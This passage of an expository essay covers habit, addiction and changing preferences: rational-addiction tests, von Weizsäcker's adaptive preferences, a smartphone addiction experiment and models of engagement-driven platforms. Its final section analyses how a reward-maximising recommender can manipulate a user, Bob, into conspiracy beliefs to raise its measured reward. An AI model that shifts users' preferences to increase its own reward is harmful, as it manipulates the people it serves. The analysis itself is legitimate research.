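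An independent measure of the stock would help in either case. A researcher could ask a listener to pick out a theme in a recording and repeat the test as she hears more music. If her enjoyment grows while her score stays flat, that skill does not explain the growth. A defender could then propose another kind of capital, but would have to say what it is and how to measure it.

Evidence about prices can also count against a particular stock. Stigler and Becker expected taxes on harmfully addictive goods to take money from addicts without reducing their use much. Becker and Murphy instead expected a lasting price rise to have a modest effect at first and a large one later, making long-run demand more elastic for addictive goods than for others. They cite estimates that even small changes in state liquor taxes have large effects on deaths from cirrhosis, a disease of heavy drinkers. Both predictions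 assume constant tastes, so neither result would count against that assumption.

Constant tastes are also compatible with deception. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as an input to what a household produces. If a jar of face cream costs p and the customer believes it yields g units of beauty, she takes the price of a unit to be p/g, and an advertisement that raises g from 1 to 2 halves that price. Stigler and Becker allow that she may believe this "correctly or incorrectly", so a false claim can lead her to buy a useless cream without changing her tastes. A system that leaves a person's preferences alone may therefore still mislead her about how well an option serves them.

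### The milk study

Becker and Murphy proposed a market test of whether addicts look ahead. Because present and future consumption of an addictive good reinforce each other, a forward-looking smoker who expects cigarettes to cost more next year will smoke less this year, while a smoker who considers only her past smoking and the present price will not. They also cite one estimate that cigarettes smoked per head had been reduced by 34 percent eleven years after the first Surgeon General's report on smoking in 1964. They take this as strong evidence that most smokers cared about distant harm. The reduction is evidence of foresight, but the report may also have changed how people felt about smoking.

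The standard version of the market test explains this year's consumption by last year's consumption, next year's consumption and the price:

c(t) = a₀ + a₁c(t−1) + a₂c(t+1) + a₃p(t).

A positive a₁ indicates that past use raises present use, and a positive a₂ indicates foresight. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the test to annual Canadian data on milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes, with series starting between 1960 and 1968. Milk, eggs and oranges appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

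The coefficient a₂ can be positive even if nobody looks ahead. Suppose consumption merely changes slowly, so that each year's deviation from the average is 0.9 times last year's plus a random shock. If we then predict one year's consumption from the years on either side, the best weights are 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5 each. Next year's consumption helps to predict this year's because it depends partly on this year's.

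Researchers try to avoid this by replacing the neighbouring years' consumption with values predicted from prices. Auld and Grootendorst checked whether this works by simulating consumers whose purchases depended only on the current price and on shocks that faded slowly. The test still tended to find rational addiction when consumption was strongly correlated from year to year, when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand, when the researcher used more predictors than necessary, or when the researcher imposed restrictions common in this literature. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that such data will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from a series that merely changes slowly. A positive result for cigarettes is therefore weak evidence of rational addiction, since the test can also give a positive result for milk.

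Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, argued that the fault lay in the equation. They replaced next year's consumption with next year's price and applied the new equation to the same Canadian data. In their version, a good counts as rationally addictive if the coefficient on last year's consumption is between 0 and 1, the coefficient on this year's price is negative, and the coefficient on next year's price differs from zero. Their estimates were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

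| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes pass, and their result is clear, since the coefficient on next year's price is about nine times its standard error. The result for milk is less clear. Its coefficient is 1.7 times its standard error, and Dragone and Raggi accept a coefficient of either sign, because people may stock up before a price rise. Milk would therefore have passed again if a somewhat longer series had given the same estimate. In their simulations, the new equation separated addiction from slow change. This is reassuring about false positives but less informative about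 real addicts, because Dragone and Raggi generated the addictive data with the same equation they then estimated.

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, also found the earlier evidence for the theory "very fragile" and looked for a better source of expected price changes. They used monthly consumption figures and state cigarette tax increases that legislatures had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Consumption fell after the announcement, before smokers had to pay the higher tax. This evidence is more persuasive than the annual series because smokers had a definite reason to expect a higher price.

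But smokers can look ahead without having constant tastes. According to Dragone and Raggi, Gruber and Köszegi also built a version of Becker and Murphy's model in which the smoker gives extra weight to the present at every date, and so keeps departing from her earlier plans. This smoker also responds to announced taxes, and the solutions of the two models have the same form, so consumption data can't sharply distinguish them. In Becker and Murphy's version, harm to other people is the only reason for the government to regulate smoking, but a smoker who keeps breaking her own plans might welcome a tax that helped her keep them.

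## Measuring gain when tastes adapt to consumption

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker thinks his colleagues kept assuming for so long that tastes are constant because they judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, the measure changes along with what it measures. In the draft *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares this measure to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table being measured. He thinks the rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length varied. Since 1971 he has looked for a rule describing how tastes change under which it still makes sense to say that a person has gained.

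### Adaptive preferences and improving steps

A basket lists the amounts of each good that a person consumes in a period. Von Weizsäcker assumes that if someone keeps consuming the same basket, her tastes settle, and we can call these settled tastes the tastes adapted to that basket. In his simplest model, tastes adapt in one period, so today's tastes are adapted to yesterday's basket.

He calls preferences adaptive if, for every pair of baskets x and y, a consumer who prefers y to x with tastes adapted to x also prefers y to x with tastes adapted to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris would still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences meet this condition automatically.

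The definition also allows a person to prefer Berlin while she lives in Berlin and Paris while she lives in Paris. A direct comparison then doesn't rank the two cities, and an economist could only advise her to stay where she is. Von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from one to the other through smaller changes, with her tastes adapting along the way. In an improving sequence, she prefers each basket to the one before it, given tastes adapted to that earlier basket. If such a sequence leads from x to y and none leads back, he counts y as better than x.

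This only works if she can't gain at every step and still end up where she started. His first theorem rules this out when preferences are adaptive and meet some further assumptions. The proof is short if we can measure enjoyment and if people enjoy each basket most when their tastes have adapted to it. Moving to a basket she prefers raises her enjoyment, and getting used to it never lowers it. So she enjoys each later basket more than she enjoyed the first one, and she can't be back at the start.

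The further assumptions matter. Suppose that someone spends her evenings at the cinema, the theatre or the opera:

| Used to | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | Theatre | Cinema | Opera |
| Theatre | Opera | Theatre | Cinema |
| Opera | Cinema | Opera | Theatre |

Every pair meets the condition for adaptive preferences, yet she can go from cinema to theatre to opera and back to cinema, improving each time. Von Weizsäcker uses a case of this form to show that adaptive preferences alone don't prevent circles. He excludes it by assuming, among other things, that quantities and preferences vary continuously and that people always prefer more of every good. Von Weizsäcker (2005) notes in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* that his theorem does not simply carry over to goods that come in whole units. A bandit's arms are whole units, so an engineer can't assume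 that checking each pair of arms will rule out circles.

The second theorem, a converse to the first, assumes that there are no circles and that what a person ends up buying at given prices does not depend on her initial tastes. It follows that her preferences are adaptive and that there is a function V, fixed over time, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. Maximising V also predicts what she buys once her tastes have settled. The published version, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014), sums up by saying that improving sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

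V only indicates which baskets a person can reach by improving steps. To treat a higher V as a gain, von Weizsäcker adds his Improvement Axiom, under which people prefer an improving sequence to staying at its first basket, even though they know their tastes will change on the way.

### Jazz and rock

A small example, adapted from one of his, shows how V arises. A listener spends J hours a week on jazz and R hours on rock, and w is the ratio of jazz to rock that she is used to. She ranks weeks by the score

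−(w/J + 1/R),

so the more jazz she is used to, the more weight she gives to it. If she is used to J hours of jazz and R hours of rock, then w = J/R and her usual week scores −2/R. A new week with J′ and R′ hours scores higher if w/J′ + 1/R′ is less than 2/R. Multiplying by R gives the condition for an improvement:

J/J′ + R/R′ < 2.

| From | To | J/J′ + R/R′ | Does she accept? | J × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
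| 2 jazz, 9 rock | 6 jazz, 5 rock | 2.13 | No | 18 to 30 |
| 2 jazz, 9 rock | 3 jazz, 7 rock | 1.95 | Yes | 18 to 21 |
| 3 jazz, 7 rock | 6 jazz, 5 rock | 1.90 | Yes | 21 to 30 |
| 6 jazz, 5 rock | 2 jazz, 9 rock | 3.56 | No | 30 to 18 |

She refuses to go straight from two hours of jazz to six, but accepts the same change in two steps. Once she is used to six hours, she can't get back by improving steps. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every improvement raises J × R, which is the function V. Improving steps therefore can't lead her in a circle, and she can reach any week with a higher product if the steps are small enough.

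V also describes her spending once her tastes have adapted. If the price of an hour of jazz doubles, the ratio of jazz to rock in her week falls by about 29 percent at first, then continues to fall to half its original level as she gets used to less jazz. At any prices, she eventually spends the same amount on jazz as on rock. Someone whose fixed preferences ranked weeks by J × R would spend equally on both from the start, so an observer who saw only the two listeners' settled purchases could not tell them apart.

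### Which rewards meet the condition

Rewards that rise with use usually meet the condition. In the earlier example of music and television, only the reward for music grew with practice. On the preference-change reading, a beginner prefers television, and someone who has listened to at least three hours of music prefers music. Each prefers what she is used to, so neither can be led in a circle, but neither can improve by switching. There are no options between the two arms, so the ordering that worked for jazz and rock doesn't show which of these listeners is better off.

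A more serious problem is that harmful addiction also meets the condition. The drug user in the earlier example prefers using to abstaining before her first dose, and prefers it more strongly after each one. Starting is therefore an improving step, and no improving step leads her to stop. Yet using in all ten rounds leaves her worse off than never using. If she counts all rounds equally, she would rather never start, and the Improvement Axiom is false for her.

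The reason is that the short proof with enjoyment assumed that people enjoy a basket most when they are used to it. That is true of the music, but people enjoy the drug less with each use. The definition of adaptive preferences requires only that they still prefer the drug to abstaining, and they can do so even as both become less enjoyable.

The economist Christoph Vanberg makes a similar criticism in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the theory. He observes that people can acquire a taste for alcohol or tobacco in just the way von Weizsäcker describes, but it isn't obvious that they would agree to it in advance. He also points out that the axiom introduces preferences over whole sequences, while everywhere else in the theory people compare baskets. Von Weizsäcker had wanted to avoid ranking one set of tastes against another because he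 thought this would bring back fixed preferences at a higher level. He keeps the comparison as small as he can, but still needs it to get from V to welfare.

His own discussion of smoking uses a different case, in which settled consumption depends on where a person starts and she can get stuck at a point better than anything near it but worse than a more distant one. He suggests that a regular smoker may be in this position, with an improving path to a life without cigarettes that she lacks the willpower to follow without help. Cigarette advertising would then be objectionable if it had put or kept her there. This is plausible for a smoker who finds each stage of cutting down better than the last. The drug user in the example has no such path, since at every stage she would rather use than abstain.

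### How satiation creates a circle

If we read satiation as a change in preferences over single songs, it violates the adaptive preferences condition. In the first table of rewards, a listener who has just heard song A prefers song B. The condition requires her to still prefer B after hearing it, but by then she prefers A again. She can switch between A and B all evening, and each switch is an improvement by her preferences at the time.

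Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive. His example is a piano owner who sells his piano for 500 euros, finds that he now values a piano at more than 700, and buys a similar one for 700. Then somebody gives him 200 euros, which puts him back where he started, although each step was a gain in his own judgment. Von Weizsäcker expects people with such preferences to learn from their losses or to lose out to people who exploit them, and takes this as a reason to think human preferences are mostly adaptive.

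But a listener who paid a penny for every switch between songs A and B would have no reason to feel cheated, because she got the varied evening she paid for. Her switches look circular only because we described her as owning one song at a time, as she might own a piano, and so treated the second play of A as a return to the start.

If she has a single ranking of whole playlists by total reward, she can never return to a playlist she has left, because every change she accepts raises the total. Alternating between the songs then counts as one playlist, and under the rebounding rule for satiation, no other playlist of two equally good songs has a higher total.

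Von Weizsäcker treats variety in much the same way. A person who has eaten meat for several days may want fish, so von Weizsäcker proposes measuring consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle. Over such periods, he expects to see habits rather than a desire for variety. For example, Argentines get used to eating a lot of meat, and adults who have never drunk alcohol tend to dislike its taste. Satiation within a week is thus compatible with adaptive preferences from one year to the next.

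The more slowly satiation wears off, the longer the period has to be. A listener may tire of jazz evenings after a month and of rock evenings a month later, and then even her rankings of single evenings will form a circle. If the swings take years, it is hard to say whether she is satiated or her taste has changed. Longer periods don't help with the student who planned to read two chapters and abandoned the plan after one, because she already ranked whole evenings and the ranking itself changed.

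### What settled demand can show

V requires a utility function that fits what people buy once their habits have settled. Von Weizsäcker proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, one exists when there are two goods, and he conjectured a more general result. Pollak gave a counterexample to the conjecture in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976). He studied habits that depend linearly on past consumption, with spending on each good rising linearly with income. He showed that a utility function fits the settled demand if and only if an additive utility function generates the short-run demand. An additive utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, so a person's taste for coffee does not depend on how much sugar she has.

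This requirement is demanding, because many goods go together or replace one another. It also limits how much we can infer from the observation that people like what they are used to. By von Weizsäcker's second theorem, if no function fits the settled demand and his other assumptions hold, some sequence of improvements must lead back to its starting point. He recalls that many theorists concluded at the time that his result could not extend beyond two goods, and nobody followed it up. His later work extends it, either by assuming that there are no such cycles or by adding conditions that exclude them. This answers the counterexample logically, but it leaves open how often real habits meet the conditions.

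Pollak analyzed demand and welfare together in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis* (1978). Even when a long-run utility function exists and fits demand, it need not measure welfare. If a drug user settles into using the drug, any function that fits her settled choices must rank using above abstaining. That function reflects the habit she ended up with but omits what she went through while forming it.

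### Adapting to a poor option

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016), a reissue of his earlier book, the philosopher Jon Elster uses the same term as von Weizsäcker, "adaptive preferences", for those that people form by coming to disparage what they can't have. The objection to counting them is that the fox may be content only because he has adapted to having little. According to the preface to the reissue, the fox "would have done better if we'd given him the grapes".

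Von Weizsäcker (2005) cites Elster and mentions the sour grapes, but says he will discuss only his own meaning of the term. His theory still contains part of a reply, because it does not treat contentment as gain. If the jazz listener loses her jazz hour by hour, with nothing in return, V falls each time, even if she ends up satisfied with what is left. Someone who refuses a big change may also have a low V, as the listener did when she turned down six hours of jazz.

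The reply has limits. Von Weizsäcker assumes that preferences are continuous and that people always prefer more of every good, so the fox would at worst be indifferent to a free grape. A fox who has come to despise grapes would turn it down, so the theory excludes the most troubling cases by assumption. In other cases, V may be impossible to observe. Von Weizsäcker believes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system of financing health care, and guesses that the three systems differ in V. If he is right, two of the three countries could improve by switching, but no country is likely to try the other systems, so we will probably not learn which two.

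Vanberg worries that a government that did know V could conclude that people are wrong about their own interests and impose the better basket on them, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker says that a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it. Vanberg replies that on this view an economist needs no single ranking of baskets, whether or not preferences are adaptive.

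A recommender could take the jazz listener from two hours to three and then to six without forcing her. She would agree to each step, although she would have refused six hours at the start. Whether agreeing to the first step counts as agreeing to the last depends partly on whether she could see where the steps were leading.

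## Whether people foresee their own habits

Stigler and Becker's conclusion about bans requires a person to know how her habit will affect her and to act on that knowledge. People may do the first without the second. For example, a listener may know that a season of opera will make her love it, yet choose each evening as if it were the only one. The strong fixed-preference reading assumes that people do both, which researchers can test by asking them for forecasts and then observing what they do.

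Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, did this with smartphones. In the spring of 2020 they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed a tracking app that recorded every five seconds which app was on screen, but not what they were viewing in it. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed to the end. Their average age was 34, two thirds had a college degree, and they spent 153 minutes a day on the six apps the experiment targeted: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

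### Payments and self-set limits

A random quarter of the participants learned three weeks in advance that they would receive $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps over a three-week period, up to $150. During that period, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than participants without the offer, a reduction of 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

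In a second, independent draw, 60 percent of participants received a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, though the surveys encouraged them to match the limits to the use they considered ideal. At some point 89 percent set a limit low enough to bind, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks the feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, but about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

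Participants forecast the effect of the payments well. Before they knew who would get the offer, they predicted on average that it would cut their use by 52 minutes a day. The people who got it also predicted that they would keep using the apps less afterwards, and if anything they overestimated how long the effect would last. Participants with neither the payments nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They did so repeatedly, even though each survey reminded them of their recent use and an accurate forecast could earn them money.

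However, people made little use of what they knew about their habits. Someone who expects to be paid for using her phone less next month, and knows that using it less now will make that easier, should start early. Allcott and colleagues calculate that fully forward-looking participants would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day in the three weeks before the payments began. Participants actually cut it by 5 minutes a day, mostly in the first half of that period, when a real preparation effect should have been weakest. In the second half they cut it by 2 minutes a day, 12 percent of the prediction.

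This may overstate the failure, because people had little to gain by preparing. By the experiment's estimates, an early cut of 16 minutes a day would have lowered use during the paid weeks by another 5 or 6 minutes a day, which was worth less than $5 in total. A person could reasonably decide not to bother. Someone deciding whether to start smoking has much more at stake, and we can't tell from the experiment whether she would think further ahead.

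### Separating habit from self-control

Allcott and colleagues describe past use with a stock s that follows the same rule as satiation in the playlist. It grows with x, the hours of use per day, and a share ρ of it carries over to the next three-week period. Satiation makes the next play less valuable, whereas this stock makes the next hour more valuable. Viewed in advance, a period's utility is

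(η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x.

Here p is the price of an hour and ξ is the basic appeal of the apps. The number η is negative, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The number ζ measures how much past use adds to the value of an hour now, and φ measures how much past use helps or harms the person regardless of what she does today. When she chooses, she acts as if there were an extra term gx, where g is temptation. She wants more in the moment than she would have chosen beforehand, which Allcott and colleagues call a self-control problem.

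The payments are used to estimate η and ρ, and the limits are used to estimate temptation. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours, so η is about −2.7. Use was still 19 and then 12 minutes a day lower after the payments ended. These reductions reflect how strong the habit is and how quickly it fades, and they imply that ρ is about 0.3. The estimate of temptation assumes that a person sets her limits according to her earlier judgment and that the limits remove temptation completely. In the first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day, or 0.4 hours, which at a slope of 2.7 makes temptation worth about $1.09 an hour. The 6-minute forecasting error corresponds to about $0.27 of this, so people seem to foresee roughly three quarters of their own temptation.

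Habit and temptation reinforce each other. Removing temptation would reduce use by the same 24 minutes a day if there were no habit. Because of habit, each reduction also weakens the desire for later use, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that use would eventually settle 48 minutes a day lower, 31 percent below its original level. This long-run figure depends heavily on the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

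φ matters most for choosing between welfare judgments, but the experiment could not measure it. Someone who considers only the present takes the effect of past use as given, so φ does not affect her choices. Two people could therefore respond identically to the payments and the limits even if past use enriches one person's life, as practice does in music, and harms the other's, as heroin does.

### What the experiment does to each reading

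The lasting effect of the payments is compatible with both readings. Using their phones less for three weeks may have changed people's preferences, or people may always have had a single ranking in which phone use is worth more to a heavy user. They may also have learned, for instance, that they did not miss Instagram, or they may have lost touch with their contacts. Allcott and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

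Participants prepared only weakly for the payments and did not act as if they took their habits into account, which counts against the strong form of the fixed-preference reading. Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction is the special case of this model in which temptation is zero and people give full weight to future habits. The estimates are far from that case, but a person who neglects her future habits can still have fixed preferences, like the drug user who looked only at the current round.

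The limits are harder to reconcile with a fixed ranking. They are a real-world version of the student's lock on the television, so the people who set them either have time-inconsistent preferences or have a ranking that also covers temptations.

Neither result necessarily holds for everyone or for today's platforms. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, that they studied only adults, and that the limits would probably have had a smaller effect if people had not been guided through setting them. They also suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. If so, a teenager who sets no limit may be neither content with her use nor unaware of a problem. She may have no earlier ranking that her present choices could violate.

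### Forecasting one's own liking

Phone users had years of experience with the apps, but people seem to forecast much less well when a product is new to them. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) distinguished three kinds of utility: the weight an outcome carries in a decision, the enjoyment a person predicts, and the enjoyment she experiences. In two experiments, people forecast how much they would like something, such as ice cream, after consuming it repeatedly over several days. Their forecasts did not predict well how their liking changed.

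A later study, *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), repeated the test with two generations. Twenty students and twenty of their parents tried two foods and two body products, all fairly unfamiliar, every day for eight days. On the first day they rated each product and predicted how much they would like it after seven daily uses. They underestimated how much their liking would change. The parents had 20 to 39 more years of experience with their own tastes but predicted no better than the students, and people who predicted well for one product did not reliably do so for another. With only forty people, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the parents. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people learn general rules about how their own tastes develop.

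People can also expect too much change. *Is variety the spice of life* describes a shopper who buys yogurt for the week, adds some vanilla to her favourite strawberry for variety, and has vanilla left over at the end. The playlist's satiation rule offers one possible explanation. Suppose that a fresh strawberry yogurt is worth 3, a vanilla one is always worth 2.5, and only a tenth of her satiation with strawberry survives until the next day. Then the seventh strawberry yogurt in a row is still worth about 2.9. But if she thinks that half of her satiation survives, she expects the seventh to be worth about 2.0, so she buys vanilla.

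She changes her plan on Sunday morning, but her ranking of breakfasts has not changed. As with the Thanksgiving turkey, she was wrong about how fast her appetite would return. If she had known the true rate, she would have bought seven strawberry yogurts on the first day.

False forecasts therefore complicate the comparison between what people plan and what they later choose, which seemed the most useful evidence for telling the readings apart. To separate mistakes from changes of preference, an experimenter could correct the forecast before asking for the plan. For example, she could tell new participants how earlier ones rated the product on the eighth day, then ask which sequence they would choose if their own ratings followed the same course. If the gap between plan and choice disappears, it came from a false belief, and if it remains, the person is judging the same experience by a different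 standard.

This would be difficult to do well, because people may not believe that their tastes will follow anyone else's, and they tend to start from how they feel now. According to *Predicting Hunger*, a 1998 article by Read and Van Leeuwen, the easiest way to predict a future preference is to adjust one's current desires for expected changes in circumstances. The article cites George Loewenstein's argument that people keep giving their current tastes a lot of weight even when these are a poor guide to the future. The phone users, by contrast, adjusted their forecasts correctly but did not use them. Asking people what they will like therefore tests something different from watching how they prepare for it.

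### Two sets of preferences at once

Self-control problems also suggest an account in which a person has two sets of preferences at once, which neither change with past choices nor combine into a single ranking. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user with impulsive preferences, called system 1, and reflective ones, called system 2. In its example, a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, thinking that the guest loves crisps, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more.

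In their model, a user watches a stream of items on a platform. While she is still interested, each item is worth v on average to her reflective side, and the time costs her W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that her reflective side wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits, the expected length of her session is

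1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected value to her reflective side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term of each formula covers the items she watches after she would have liked to stop. Her reflective side knows all this when it decides whether she visits, so she stays away if the expected value is negative.

The table shows how the platform can lengthen sessions when W is 1:

| Content | v | q | p | Items watched | Value to the user |
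|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

In both the second and third rows, the session grows from 2 items to 3, but the user is better off in one and worse off in the other. A platform that sees only session length cannot tell the two cases apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her sessions grow until the visit is worth nothing to her, and after that she quits entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

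The user in the last row has no inner conflict and watches more because each video gives her less of what she came for, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement gives a user strictly less value than the best content for her, it is either more moreish than that content or holds her interest longer while giving less value per item. Engagement is nearly as good a target as her welfare if no content is very moreish and all items are worth about the same.

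Removing all moreishness could also leave the user worse off, since it may come with quality. Suppose that v = 3 + 2p, with q and W as in the first row. The user does best at p = 0.5, where she watches 3 items and gets a value of 5, compared with 4 at p = 0. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.88, where she watches more than 9 items and gets no value.

In this account, unlike the preference-change reading, watching does not alter either set of preferences. The item the user has just seen affects which set controls her next choice. In a variant of the model, her reflective side tires of the content, with the value of each item falling by a constant proportion, while her impulsive side is as easily hooked as before. If a bandit's reward is whether she watches the next video, the rewards may suggest steady interest in content she has long since stopped valuing.

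A short interruption could help distinguish the accounts. If an hour of videos has changed what a viewer wants, she should still want more after a pause of a few minutes. Satiation would also have started to wear off by then, making the next video more attractive. If she leaves when a pause gives her time to think, a momentary impulse was probably keeping her there. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many users leave straight after a break, ask users how long they wanted to stay, and check whether the number of visitors is falling while sessions grow longer.

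The phone experiment included a version of this test. When people reached a limit they had set, some could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. In June 2026 Allcott and colleagues were still studying these delays with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. They expect that if temptation fades quickly, even a short delay will bring a user's choice closer to what she would have wanted in advance.

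Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than derive from the model, that a person's reflective side is the one to serve and that its preferences are her actual ones. They also leave out habit formation, which roughly doubled the estimated long-run effect of temptation in the phone experiment. A person's reflective side may also develop with exposure, so even on reflection she could be wrong in advance about what is good for her.

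This creates a problem for a test that Allcott and colleagues propose in their 2026 brief. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use in the future. The test works for users who know how the feature will affect them. But a beginner who expects string quartets to bore her might also choose in advance to block them, even though she would come to value them.

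## Conspiracy videos and a personal trainer, two stories with the same numbers

The beginner who blocks string quartets and the concert-goer she might have become would score the same evening differently, but a reward table holds only one score for it. The decision process of Carroll and colleagues holds both. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states, or frames of mind, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The rule becomes

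T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change the person's frame of mind from θ to θ′ as well as the world from s to s′. R_θ(s, a, s′) stands for the score that a person in the frame of mind θ gives to a step. The model describes one person, while *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) looks at changing values across a whole population.

### Bob before and after the videos

The main example has two frames of mind, two actions and a world that stays the same. At each step, a system either shows Bob conspiracy videos or does nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and a step without them turns him back. "Natural Bob" and "influenced Bob" are the same man in the two frames of mind, and they give these scores:

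| Who scores | Doing nothing | Showing the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob scores a step the same way, whatever Bob believes when it happens. Natural Bob never wants the videos, even for a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants them, even for a future where he has stopped being one.

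Bob starts in his natural frame of mind. If the system shows him the videos throughout, his real-time reward is natural Bob's −100 for the first step and influenced Bob's 100 for each later one. The last two columns give each Bob's score for all three steps:

| Plan | Real-time reward, two steps | Real-time reward, three steps | Natural Bob, three steps | Influenced Bob, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
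| Do nothing | 20 | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Show the videos | 0 | 100 | −300 | 300 |

A system that maximises real-time reward leaves Bob alone if it plans over two steps, but if it plans over three or more, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. At the start, Bob would have given that plan the lowest possible score. Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous, which means no plan is best according to every reward function the person can come to have.

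Bob has adaptive preferences in von Weizsäcker's sense, like the person who prefers whichever city she lives in, and comparing his two lives directly doesn't rank them. Real-time reward does rank them, but only by adding a score Bob gives under one set of preferences to scores he gives under the other.

A bandit algorithm would record much less than the two tables contain. It would record rewards of −100, then 100, then 100 for one arm, a rising sequence like the one from practising music. Somebody quite different could produce the same record. Suppose a woman's first swim in cold water is miserable and scores −100, and every later swim scores 100. A day at home scores 10 before she has the habit, and −100 once she has it and feels restless. She knew and agreed with all this before the first swim, so even then she scored the second and third swims at 100 each. By her own judgment at the start,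 three swims total 100 and three days at home total 30, so the fixed-preference reading describes her correctly.

As with the two students, Bob and the swimmer differ in ratings that a log leaves out. A person in either frame of mind can rate either action taken in either frame of mind, which makes eight possible ratings. A log can contain only four of these, and Bob and the swimmer agree on all four. An interviewer could get at the others by asking Bob, before he has seen any videos, how he would score watching a conspiracy video on a day when he already believed in conspiracies. He may correctly predict that he would enjoy it then and still score it at −100 now.

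### Adding one Bob's scores to the other's

If the system turns Bob, he loses 100 once and gains more at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding from these numbers that the system should turn him after all requires two contested assumptions. The assumptions are that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that a point on natural Bob's scale is worth the same as a point on influenced Bob's.

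The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If we subtract 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores, doing nothing gets −200 and the videos get 0. He still ranks all plans of the same length as he did before, because every plan has lost the same amount. But the real-time total for the videos is now −100 however long they continue, while doing nothing earns 10 a step, so the best plan is to leave Bob alone. The result changed even though neither Bob's ranking did, because it depends on the level of influenced Bob's scores, and his preferences between plans of the same length do not determine that level.

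A defender of real-time reward can reply that natural Bob scored the first video too leniently. If he hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should reflect everything that follows. Over three steps, a score of −171 would be enough, because the videos would then total 29, just below the 30 for doing nothing. But influenced Bob could raise his own score from 100 to 101, which would put the videos ahead again, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. A simpler problem is that if natural Bob's score for the first video already covers the later ones, adding influenced Bob's scores for those counts them twice.

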